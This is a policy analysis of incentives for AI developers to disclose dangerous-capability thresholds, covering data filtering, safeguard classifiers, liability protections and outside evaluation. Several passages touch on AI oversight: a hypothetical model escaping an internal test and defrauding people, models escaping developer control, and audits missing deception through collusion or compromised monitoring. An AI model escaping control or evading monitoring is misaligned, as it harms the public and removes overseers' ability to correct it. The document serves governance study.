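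In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested the same idea on specialised biology models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. When predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models gained 99% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins. The filter thus did little harm to performance on other proteins, but its effect on viruses was uneven, with most of the loss in a single family.

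Such a filter makes a model less useful to customers who are scientists and need the material it removes. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that companies that keep control of their models could train them without the sensitive material and let only trusted users connect them to a database that contains it. Another remedy is to make a separate version by training the filtered model on the removed material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) expects this to be fairly efficient because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. The same paper warns that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both harmful and legitimate uses.

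Unlike the other safeguards, data filtering may leave a developer with nothing to admit. The developer tests the model with the other safeguards switched off, but a model that never learned the dangerous material may still fall below the threshold. But a developer has to filter the data before training the model, and therefore before testing it, so filtering is a poor response to an unwelcome result.

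### What developers already share

Anyone can download some safeguards for free. Meta's Llama Guard models label a request or an answer as safe or unsafe under a standard list of hazards, from defamation and self-harm to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 for anyone to use and modify, applies a policy that the user writes, so it can in principle cover any danger that a developer can describe. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and expensive to run on all traffic.

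ROOST, a non-profit launched in February 2025 with support from OpenAI, Google and others, distributes free software that helps online platforms find and review harmful content. Child safety was an early priority, and ROOST also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer could use ROOST's tools to organise its reviewers, but they were not designed to control a model that can help make weapons. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtering code along with their models.

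None of these tools would satisfy a policy like Anthropic's by itself. A filter is only one of the company's protections for CB-1, the lower chemical and biological threshold. An open classifier gives a developer a starting point for the filter, but the developer would still need evidence that the filter withstands determined attackers, which means repeating much of the testing that Anthropic paid for.

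The member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A warning from another member can help a company fix its filter, but a company without a filter would still have to get one. The Forum also publishes accounts of its members' methods. One report, on outside assessment, describes current practices but sets no standards, so a developer could not satisfy its own policy just by citing the report.

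Companies share some safeguards simply by publishing their methods. Anthropic reports that other companies have installed bioweapons classifiers similar to its own, and Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a low-compute first stage to identify biology questions and pass them to a stronger check. In June 2026 Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the severity of methods that defeat a model's safeguards. Severity depends on how much dangerous ability a method unlocks, for how many tasks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Anthropic also promised to give new safeguards to the US government for independent testing. If other companies could see the results, a developer that borrowed a filter could cite them instead of repeating the tests, though competition law may limit how closely rivals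 cooperate.

### What each company has to provide for itself

A working classifier is harder to share than the method behind it. To train theirs, Sharma and colleagues generated harmful answers with a model that lacked the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. They published the approach but left out some details to protect the system. The Frontier Model Forum report likewise warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help people exploit them. A classifier is also more likely to leak if dozens of companies hold it than if only one does. A second developer could more safely adapt the published constitution and generate its own training examples.

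The biggest recent saving in computing doesn't transfer directly to other companies either, because Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another company would need to train a probe for its own model. Without the probe, their two-stage filter uses 27.8% as much computing as the previous generation. If that generation added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, the two-stage filter would add about 6.6%, compared with 0.8% for the version with the probe. The classifiers should transfer better, since the 2025 work indicated that resistance to attack depends mainly on the classifier and less on the model it guards.

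A developer could instead send its traffic through a filter that another company runs, but its customers might object. Anthropic decided in June to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so that it could detect complicated attacks. By September it was offering businesses new protections that it described as equivalent to keeping no data, Axios reported. Customers who worry about what their own supplier stores would probably worry more about one of its competitors reading their conversations.

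Monitoring takes people as well as software. Anthropic announced a team to watch its channels around the clock for reports of serious weaknesses. A contractor could perhaps do this for several small developers, but each developer would still need staff with the authority to change a filter or withdraw a model at short notice.

Security for the weights depends even more on the individual company, because it involves that company's own buildings, machines and employees. Companies can share designs and warnings, but each has to implement them itself. A 2024 RAND study defined five levels of weight security, the highest of which should stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. There is no finished design for that level to share. RAND judged it out of reach for the time being and, as Anthropic notes, thought it would probably require help from national security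 agencies. Anthropic's recommendations for the automated research threshold call for protection against similar attackers, so sharing would do little to reduce the cost of admitting that a model has crossed that threshold.

Developers that publish their models' weights cannot rely on filters, vetting or monitoring, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them, and the company cannot recall the copies. Removing dangerous material before training is one of the few protections that stay with the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that it resisted tampering more than ten times as well as safeguards added after training. But in the protein models, Maiwald and colleagues found that people with modest computing resources and the relevant data could restore what the filter had removed, and they call the protection of published models "an unsolved problem". If such a developer admits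 that its model has crossed a threshold, it may have to stop publishing the weights, and a shared filter would not make up for that.

### Have cheaper safeguards led to earlier admissions?

No developer is known to have admitted or assumed that a model had crossed a capability threshold because safeguards had become cheaper. Anthropic described its first classifiers in January 2025, activated its stronger protections that May, and published the much cheaper version in January 2026. Its admission therefore came after a filter was available but before the computing cost fell sharply. Having a filter ready may have made the decision easier, but Anthropic says it developed the classifiers because its policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models.

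In April 2026 the company restricted its first Mythos-class model because of the danger, although it did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release. The lack of safeguards delayed wider sales but did not stop the company from disclosing the danger. Other developers' statements don't help the argument either. O'Brien and colleagues quote OpenAI on its precautionary decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and Google DeepMind's warning that later revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach a threshold. Neither passage mentions the cost of safeguards.

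The most suggestive evidence is how differently Anthropic acted at lower and higher thresholds. When it could not tell whether a model had crossed a lower threshold, it treated the model as if it had and installed the safeguards, at what Anthropic calls reasonable cost. At the higher thresholds, where it feared that a single company could not build the required safeguards, it rewrote its policy before its models reached them. This is what one would expect if a company is more willing to resolve doubts against itself when it can install the safeguards at reasonable cost. But this is the record of one company, and Anthropic also attributed the policy change to unclear evidence and a political climate hostile to regulation.

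If safeguards were cheap, a company might also install a filter without announcing anything. The public would be safer, but regulators would not learn what the model can do. Still, the company would lose less by admitting the capability later, because its safeguards would already be in place and customers who dislike filters would already have left. Only legal exposure and government action would still discourage an admission, as they would under a law that required safeguards on every large model.

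## Protecting developers from liability for risks they disclose

Even if safeguards cost almost nothing and every competitor had to install them, a developer would still have reason to avoid admitting a danger in writing, because the admission could add to its legal exposure (E). That exposure comes from tort law, the mostly state-level rules under which people sue those who wrongfully injure them or damage their property. California's Senate Bill 53 does not add to the exposure, because it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to the law firm Skadden's guide to the statute, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

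### What an admission adds to a lawsuit

The most likely claim is negligence. The claimant has to show that the developer took less care than it reasonably should have, and that this caused harm that was reasonably foreseeable. If someone uses a model to make a chemical weapon, the developer might argue that it had no reason to expect this. That argument is hard to defend if the developer has itself reported that the model could help a person with an undergraduate science degree to do it. If the developer released the model with few protections, the claimant might also argue recklessness, meaning that the developer knowingly disregarded a serious danger. Courts can award punitive damages for recklessness as well as compensation.

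In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) doubts that foreseeability does much to limit liability for AI. A railway can cause only certain kinds of harm, but intelligence underlies everything people do, so a misuse that the maker of a human-level AI could not have foreseen is hard to name. If courts accept this, a developer's admission adds little to what claimants can already show. But a dated finding about a particular weapon and kind of user is stronger evidence than a general awareness that people may misuse a model.

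An invented example shows how E could reach the $30 million used earlier. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leads to $1 billion in claims, and an admission raises the claimants' chance of winning from 40% to 70%. The admission then adds 0.1 × 0.3 × $1 billion = $30 million to the developer's expected damages. Ball notes that very few tort cases reach trial, so the developer would probably pay most of this in settlements.

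Silence has its own legal risks. Claimants in American lawsuits can usually demand a company's internal documents, including its test results. If the documents show that the company knew its model had crossed a threshold and told the public otherwise, the claimants can prove both knowledge and deceit. Suppose this raises their chance of winning to 90%. If the documents always came out after a disaster, silence would add $50 million to expected damages (0.1 × 0.5 × $1 billion), more than the admission would. If they came out half the time, it would add $25 million. In the cost inequality, these damages count towards F, the penalty for an exposed false denial. A company can't reliably avoid liability by skipping the tests, because courts in negligence cases also consider what it should have known.

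An admission can help a developer's defence if the developer also installed filters promptly, because together they show that it took care. An admission does the most damage to a company that then did little about the danger, so a carelessly designed liability shield would most help companies that don't deserve the protection.

Lawsuits over misuse have already begun. Relatives of a school shooting victim have sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT told the attacker how to use a gun and when to strike to cause the most casualties, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of facilitating a deadly shooting at Florida State University, wants a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots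 participate in crimes. Neither case depends on a threshold finding, but a proposal to reduce liability will have to compete with demands like Florida's.

### Five kinds of protection

Lawmakers have at least five ways to protect a developer that discloses a danger, and victims would lose much more under some than under others.

| Protection | Cost it reduces | What victims lose |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for resulting harm | All of E, plus damages the developer might have owed without any admission | Compensation from the developer |
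| Bar on using the disclosure as evidence | The part of E that comes from the document itself | One piece of proof, but not the right to sue |
| Lower penalties for self-reporting | Fines, which are part of G (government action) | Nothing directly, but a large discount could weaken deterrence |
| Protection for good-faith forecasts | Lawsuits and fines over predictions that prove wrong (parts of E and G) | Redress for relying on a mistaken prediction |
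| Secrecy from public-records requests | Publicity, which adds to E and to L (business lost to rivals) | Early warning and an easy source of evidence |

Immunity would remove much more than E. It would also remove the $40 million in damages (0.1 × 0.4 × $1 billion) that a developer in the calculation above would expect to pay even if it said nothing.

Barring the use of a developer's risk disclosures as evidence against it would be much more proportionate to the problem. American courts already apply a similar rule to repairs. Claimants generally cannot use repairs that a company makes after an accident to prove that it was negligent beforehand. Without this rule, a company might delay repairs to avoid creating evidence against itself. The same reasoning applies to a developer that hesitates to write down what its tests show, although the repair rule does not cover warnings issued before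 anyone is hurt.

Forecasts need separate treatment because an honest forecast can be wrong. If a developer announces that its next model will probably cross CB-2, the higher biological and chemical threshold, and loses customers, but the model then stays below the threshold, investors might claim that the announcement misled them. American securities law protects many financial forecasts that carry adequate warnings, and lawmakers could extend that protection to forecasts about capabilities. But this could also protect a company that wrongly predicted its model would stay below a threshold. The company could claim it made the forecast in good faith, and the ambiguity of the tests would make that claim hard to disprove.

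Keeping reports secret already has some support in the industry. Anthropic proposes that developers report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days, and that these reports be exempt from public-records laws. The incidents include theft of a model's weights and a loss of control that injures someone. A finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold would not count as an incident, and Anthropic wants developers to publish their models' dangerous capabilities. Even with this exemption, a claimant could demand the report from the developer during a lawsuit, and the officials who received it could act on it.

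### Who would get immunity, and for what

The main proposals so far would grant immunity, the kind of protection that takes most from victims.

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards. Developers could choose to be certified by one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. In return, certified developers would be immune from all tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing their models. Since the private bodies would compete for developers, some might lower their standards. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its immunity.

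Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks, whose operators are largely protected from lawsuits over their customers' crimes. He also argues that claimants tend to sue the richest company available. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it harmed someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, however small its share of the blame. Ball also cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in lawsuits, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But his plan would replace these lawsuits with certification rather than a compensation fund. A person injured by someone who misused a certified model could sue only the wrongdoer, who might have no money.

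Certified developers could still be sued over their own use of a model, for example if it escaped from an internal test and defrauded people. They could also still face ordinary claims over workplace injuries and claims under consumer protection, civil rights and environmental statutes. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose its immunity altogether. Ball also suggests a weaker version in which full immunity would apply only to incidents that caused less than, say, $500 million in property damage. Above that, the law could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise, or it could offer no protection.

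How much this immunity protects a developer depends on the threshold. CB-1, Anthropic's lower biological and chemical threshold, concerns the help a model could give to people who would misuse it, so a certified developer that admitted crossing it would have little to fear from tort claims. The automated research threshold is partly about what a model might do inside the developer's own laboratories, and the developer would have no immunity for harm that came from there.

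Ball's plan is still a proposal. According to Transformer, Connecticut's General Assembly passed a bill in 2026 for a related voluntary pilot programme, in which independent organisations would assess AI systems.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act; U.S. Congress, 2025) is much narrower. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card (a technical description that covers testing and limitations) and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and tell professionals how the model is known to fail. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

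The Act would do almost nothing for a developer worried about admitting that its model can help to make weapons. It would protect developers only from liability for errors that occur when a professional uses the model to serve a client, which excludes use by a terrorist. The bill also defines an error as a false, misleading or incomplete output or a failure to perform a task, so a correct explanation of how to make a nerve agent would not count as one.

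One clause that could still be useful elsewhere gives a developer 30 days to update its public documents after it discovers a new and material way its product fails. A developer that misses the deadline has no immunity for harm the omission causes after that date. A similar clause for capability thresholds would make immunity depend on prompt admission, so staying silent would become legally riskier than disclosing.

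Lummis introduced the bill on June 12, 2025. It has not left the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *RISE Act of 2025* (2025). AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The third proposal, Senate Bill 3444 in Illinois, comes closest to covering threshold findings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", which kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something, largely by itself, that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, a developer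 must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published and followed a safety protocol that describes its thresholds and how it decides whether a model has reached them. When it releases the model, it must publish a report summarising the test results and its response to any risks.

The Illinois bill would grant a developer immunity only when the damage was very large, whereas under the weaker version of Ball's proposal, a developer would lose full immunity in that case. Under the bill, if a weapon attack seriously injured 99 people and damaged little property, the victims could sue the developer, but they could not if it seriously injured 100.

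OpenAI testified in support of the bill, and its sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI". Anthropic announced its opposition in April, Fortune (2026) reported. In May, according to Transformer, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbor and that some people had mistaken its silence on that provision for an endorsement. The bill missed several committee deadlines, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

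### Immunity regardless of the finding

Ball's proposal would protect certified developers, Lummis's would protect those that document their products for professionals, and the Illinois bill would protect those that publish a protocol and a report. None of the three protects developers specifically for reporting that a model crossed a threshold, so a developer that reported a model below the threshold could receive the same immunity as one that reported a crossing.

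Immunity can also make denial cheaper if a developer keeps it after its denial is exposed. In the original example, admitting costs 150, while denying carries a 20% chance of a 400 penalty, for an expected cost of 80. Suppose damages to victims make up 150 of that 400. If immunity covers those damages even after exposure, the penalty falls to 250 and the expected cost of denying falls to 50. Immunity also removes E, which lowers the cost of admitting to 120. Denying is still cheaper by 70, so the developer still denies, and victims lose their compensation without the public learning anything new.

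Under the Illinois bill, a developer might well keep its immunity if it summarised its test results accurately but drew a conclusion that they did not support, because a court might not consider this reckless. The bill also gives developers a reason not to look for new risks, because a developer need not publish either document for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from a model that it has already evaluated in a similar way.

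Ball's exception for deceit deals with part of this problem. If a developer loses its immunity when it lies, the penalty for an exposed lie stays at 400, while the loss from admitting still falls to 120. Admitting would then have the lower expected loss if the chance of exposure exceeded 30%, compared with 37.5% without the immunity. Annual audits might help to raise the chance of exposure. But a company that interprets ambiguous results in its own favour may not be deceitful, so the exception would not cover many of the most likely false denials.

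### The right price for coming forward

Economists have worked out how lenient the law should be to people who report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to a standard model in which an authority catches only some offenders. Its central result is easy to derive if offenders care only about their average cost.

Let p be the chance that the authority catches an offender, F the penalty and b the offender's gain from breaking the rule. Without self-reporting, the expected penalty is p × F, so people break the rule when b is greater than p × F. Suppose the authority now offers anyone who comes forward a penalty r that is certain but smaller than F. Offenders will choose the smaller of r and p × F. Knowing this in advance, people will break the rule only when b exceeds that smaller amount.

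If r equals p × F, offenders lose nothing by reporting. Their expected penalty is still p × F, so the same people break the rule as before. Setting r slightly lower gives offenders a reason to report, with almost no loss of deterrence.

If an offender has a 20% chance of being caught (p = 0.2) and the full fine is 400 (F = 400), staying silent costs 80 on average. Offenders will therefore report themselves only if the reduced fine for doing so (r) is at most 80. When r is 80, a company that would gain 70 from breaking the rule has no reason to break it, whether or not it would report itself. If r were 50, the company would break the rule, report itself and keep a profit of 20.

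Self-reporting has two advantages in Kaplow and Shavell's analysis. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect the offenders who report, and offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one, which benefits those who dislike risk. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have broken a rule and the authority investigates 20% of companies. If all 100 report themselves, it can investigate 20% of the remaining 900, or 180 companies instead of 200. It has to keep investigating, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to report. The savings would be small in an industry with a handful of frontier developers, and learning about a dangerous model sooner would probably be worth more.

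But crossing a capability threshold is not an offence, so a developer that admits it promptly owes no fine for the authority to discount. The other costs of admission still act like a penalty for reporting, and the limit of 80 applies to their total. In the example they come to 150, or 120 without E, so leniency from regulators would not be enough on its own.

The result applies more directly to a developer that wants to correct a false denial it has already made. The false statement may be an offence, and a lower penalty for correcting it would make it easier for the company to come forward. But a reduction matters little if the full penalty is small. Senate Bill 315, the AI safety law that Illinois did enact, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Violations include false or misleading statements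 about catastrophic risk. At a 20% chance of exposure, the expected fine for a first false statement is at most $200,000. Waiving it would make almost no difference to a company that stands to lose $150 million by telling the truth.

If the discount were always available, a company could deny the capability, sell the model for a year and confess when it heard that investigators were coming. By then, the chance of exposure might have doubled to 40%, so the company would pay up to 160 to settle. An authority could prevent this by offering the discount only before an investigation begins and raising the charge with each month of delay.

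### Whether a bar on evidence would meet the companies' objections

The two leading American developers that have published plans for federal legislation both oppose broad immunity. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic recommends that compliance with a federal regime not in itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. This rules out both Ball's plan and his softer alternative, in which the law would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also wants penalties for developers that make intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required evaluations or disclosures.

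OpenAI's position is less definite. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, calls for liability rules that preserve accountability for severe harms and do not provide "blanket safe harbors". In a commentary, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology calls this "a stance rather than a standard" (Khan, 2026). She points out that liability usually depends on how a company behaved, for example whether it was negligent, and not only on how much harm resulted. In her view, a workable law would have to define the standard of care, specify who can sue, and settle whether compliance is a safe harbor or merely evidence that the developer was careful.

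A narrow bar on evidence could be consistent with both positions. Suppose a state stopped claimants from using a developer's published threshold finding to prove that a harm was foreseeable. Claimants could still sue and use test results, internal messages and testimony from employees. The bar would not apply if the developer knew the finding was false or failed to install the safeguards it required. Without that last condition, the rule would help companies that described a danger and then ignored it.

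OpenAI's objection to blanket protection would not apply to a rule that only barred the use of a developer's own warnings as evidence against it, because claimants could still hold the developer responsible. OpenAI also wants legal certainty for developers that share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. The rule would serve a similar purpose, since developers would have less reason to fear that their warnings would be used against them in court.

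Anthropic's text is harder to satisfy because it would have federal law leave state common-law claims, including negligence, intact. A federal bar on evidence would not create immunity or a presumption, or excuse a developer from liability as a safe harbor does, but it would interfere with these claims by limiting what claimants may prove in state courts. A state could avoid this conflict by adopting the rule for its own courts.

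Khan's question about compliance also needs an answer here. If claimants cannot cite an admission to show that the developer knew of the danger, it would be unfair to let the developer cite it to show that it was careful. The law could let the developer give up the protection so that both sides could use the admission. A developer that had responded well to its own finding might prefer this.

The bar would remove more of E when test results are ambiguous than when they are clear. If the tests plainly show a dangerous capability, claimants can use them to prove foreseeability and don't need the developer's conclusion. When the results are ambiguous, the developer's own judgment may be the most damaging evidence against it. These are also the cases in which a developer can most easily persuade itself that its model is below the threshold. The bar would have to cover only the finding, though.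 If it also covered the test results, a company could keep its most incriminating data from a jury by putting it in a report.

Suppose the bar cuts E by half, from 30 to 15. Admitting would still cost 135, compared with 80 for denying, so the bar alone would not change the developer's decision. But if one developer's admission binds every developer with a comparable model, the first company to admit the capability faces a cost of 90. The bar reduces this to 75, slightly less than the 80 that the company expects to pay for staying silent. Immunity would remove E entirely and reduce the cost to 60, but victims would lose their compensation even though halving E already makes admitting cheaper than staying silent.

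## Having outside bodies decide whether a threshold is crossed

Common rules, shared safeguards and legal protection would all leave developers to judge whether their own models cross a threshold. A body that does not sell the model could make that judgment instead. Crossing a threshold would still burden the developer, but the developer could no longer avoid that burden by concluding that its model was below the threshold.

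### Why the developer might be the wrong judge

In the invented example, admitting the capability costs a developer $150 million, while denying it costs $80 million on average. That difference can influence how the company interprets ambiguous results. An outside evaluator that earns the same fee whatever it concludes doesn't have that incentive.

Having an outside body decide would also help executives answer to investors. If a chief executive announces that a model has crossed a threshold while competitors with similar models announce nothing, shareholders may ask why the company gave up sales voluntarily. They can't ask this if an agency made the finding. A body that assessed every developer could also determine which models are comparable, which is necessary if one company's crossing a threshold is to bind the others.

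But because a crossing would cost as much as before, the developer would have a reason to influence the evidence. Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of finding a crossing if it sees everything, and a 50% chance if the developer hides the most worrying results. Hiding them would save the developer 0.4 × $150 million = $60 million on average, before any penalty for doing so.

Outside evaluators also make mistakes, and a mistaken finding that a model is below the threshold would do more damage if it were binding. The developer could sell the model without safeguards and cite the finding in its defence. A law could limit this by letting the outside body overrule a developer that denies its model has crossed the threshold, but not one that admits it has. Anthropic could then still have applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, even if an evaluator had found the model below the threshold.

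### From review to determination

The least intrusive design is a review of the developer's own report. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require each large developer to engage an evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would not be allowed a financial interest in the developer. It would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and have a right to reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review of the report's reasoning and redactions, and say whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. The developer would normally choose the evaluator and pay for the work, although Anthropic also suggests government money or a common industry fund.

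An outside evaluator that runs its own tests depends less on the developer's account. OpenAI proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it has enough staff and expertise. The developer would not choose the evaluator, and public money would fund it. CAISI would assess a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the resulting risk, with help from national security agencies and access to classified computing. It could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model anyway.

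OpenAI would add two kinds of private assessment. A third party hired by the developer would audit each year whether the company followed its own safety framework and the law. Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically examine matters that pre-release tests can miss, such as powerful models that a company uses only internally.

Under a stronger design, a licensed evaluator's finding would bind the developer. A statute might, for example, require a developer to install the safeguards for CB-1, Anthropic's lower biological and chemical threshold, as soon as the evaluator reports that a model has crossed it. The developer could choose from a list of licensed organisations, or an agency could assign one and pay it from an industry fund. The evaluator would need access to the model without its safeguards and to the developer's internal results. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei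 suggests something close to this, in which private organisations, authorised and inspected by the government, could evaluate models against set standards. But he would leave the decision to block a model to the government.

A government agency could also do both jobs. Amodei compares such an agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, and he wants the government to be able to stop or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards. The agency's staff could test the model, with funding from taxpayers or the industry, and the agency could have legal power to demand documents. In its framework, Anthropic describes government evaluation as the ideal and expects that it might eventually replace private evaluators.

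### When the evaluator disagrees

Under most of these proposals, an outside body reviews the developer's finding, which stands until somebody acts on a disagreement. In a commentary on OpenAI's plan, Khan observes that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory. A developer that rejects CAISI's finding risks reputational damage and later lawsuits, but neither would undo a catastrophe.

Anthropic's framework gives a disagreement more force. One option would let an agency act on any of four violations:

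- The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. A developer therefore could not avoid these penalties by giving the evaluator too little time. But the agency would still have to decide to act, and under some versions of the proposal it would have to sue.

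The last violation also concerns the risk that remains after safeguards, whereas a capability threshold concerns what the model can do without them. Suppose a developer says its model is below CB-1, while the evaluator thinks it is above but considers the existing filters adequate for now. The agency then has no violation to act on. The developer has not accepted the duties that go with CB-1, so it could later loosen the filters more easily.

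Review can raise p, the chance of exposure, but the penalty F depends on what happens after exposure. If a reviewer exposes every unsupported denial but the resulting criticism costs the developer only $100 million in lost trust and sales, denying is still cheaper than admitting, which costs $150 million. If exposure reliably leads to the full $400 million penalty, catching just over 37.5% of false denials is enough to make admitting cheaper.

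Anthropic's later draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would make official action harder. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

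According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. A judge would therefore make the binding decision on whether a catastrophe is imminent. A finding that a model could help a science graduate make a weapon would probably not be enough by itself.

### How much the evaluator has to see

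An evaluator that sees little cannot safely overrule a developer that sees everything. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access:

- **AL1 (black-box):** The evaluator sends requests to the model and reads its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. The developer may switch off filters or supply a version that does not refuse, but it gives little information about how it built the model.
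- **AL2 (grey-box):** The evaluator can also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and train the model further on its own examples. The developer supplies substantial information about its data, tests and safeguards.
- **AL3 (white-box):** The evaluator can examine and alter the model's internal activity and has comprehensive information, including full reports of the developer's own tests.

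Giving evaluators more access reduces both missed capabilities and false alarms. With further training, they can bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss, and with fuller information, they can see when an alarming result came from a badly designed test. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when decisions about release depend on the evaluation. Release decisions would usually depend on the evaluation if the determination were binding.

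An auditor who examines only a company's main product might correctly clear it and miss a more dangerous research model, or a customer's version with weaker guardrails. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore propose auditing the whole company. This matters especially for the automated research threshold, because a model can speed up research inside the company without going on sale. Brundage and colleagues define four AI assurance levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

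| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to elicit, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the areas sampled, secret training, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that involves collusion or compromised monitoring |
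| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors test one system and largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they also repeat a sample of the company's tests, read internal records and interview staff, so they can catch a company that reports only its favourable results. These checks would expose many of the most likely false denials, in which a company interprets mixed evidence too favourably. A company could still deceive the auditors by hiding a whole model.

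AAL-3 adds continuous monitoring and the authority to examine anything in the company. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections and checks on the computing hardware, and could support a treaty between rival states. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

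They also propose that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without a good reason. An evaluator judging whether a model had crossed a threshold could presume that it had. The developer in the earlier calculation would then gain nothing by openly refusing to hand over its worst results. It could still gain by concealing that they existed, unless an employee told the evaluator or the audit was thorough enough to find them.

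### The dispute over OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

The most direct call for an outside body to decide whether a threshold has been crossed concerns OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, at which the company says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model crosses this threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up this pace for several months.

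A 2026 post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that independent bodies must decide whether a model has crossed the line, because OpenAI has a huge commercial interest in continuing. It points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber dangers, but the system card listed no outside evaluator for self-improvement. Self-improvement was the only tracked category without one.

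The post also objects to the threshold itself. If "several months" means six, OpenAI could progress at five times the 2024 rate for six months, making 30 months' worth of progress, before it had to stop. OpenAI also doesn't define a generation of models or explain how to compare one generation with another. The post tentatively suggests halting instead when a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference.

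These objections weaken the case for changing only who decides. An outside body that applied OpenAI's wording would have to decide what counts as a generation and how long "several months" is, so it would have as much room for interpretation as the company does now. The two-month test leaves less room, but it would be slow and expensive to build because somebody has to establish how long such tasks take people. A model might also pass it on programming tasks without being able to direct research.

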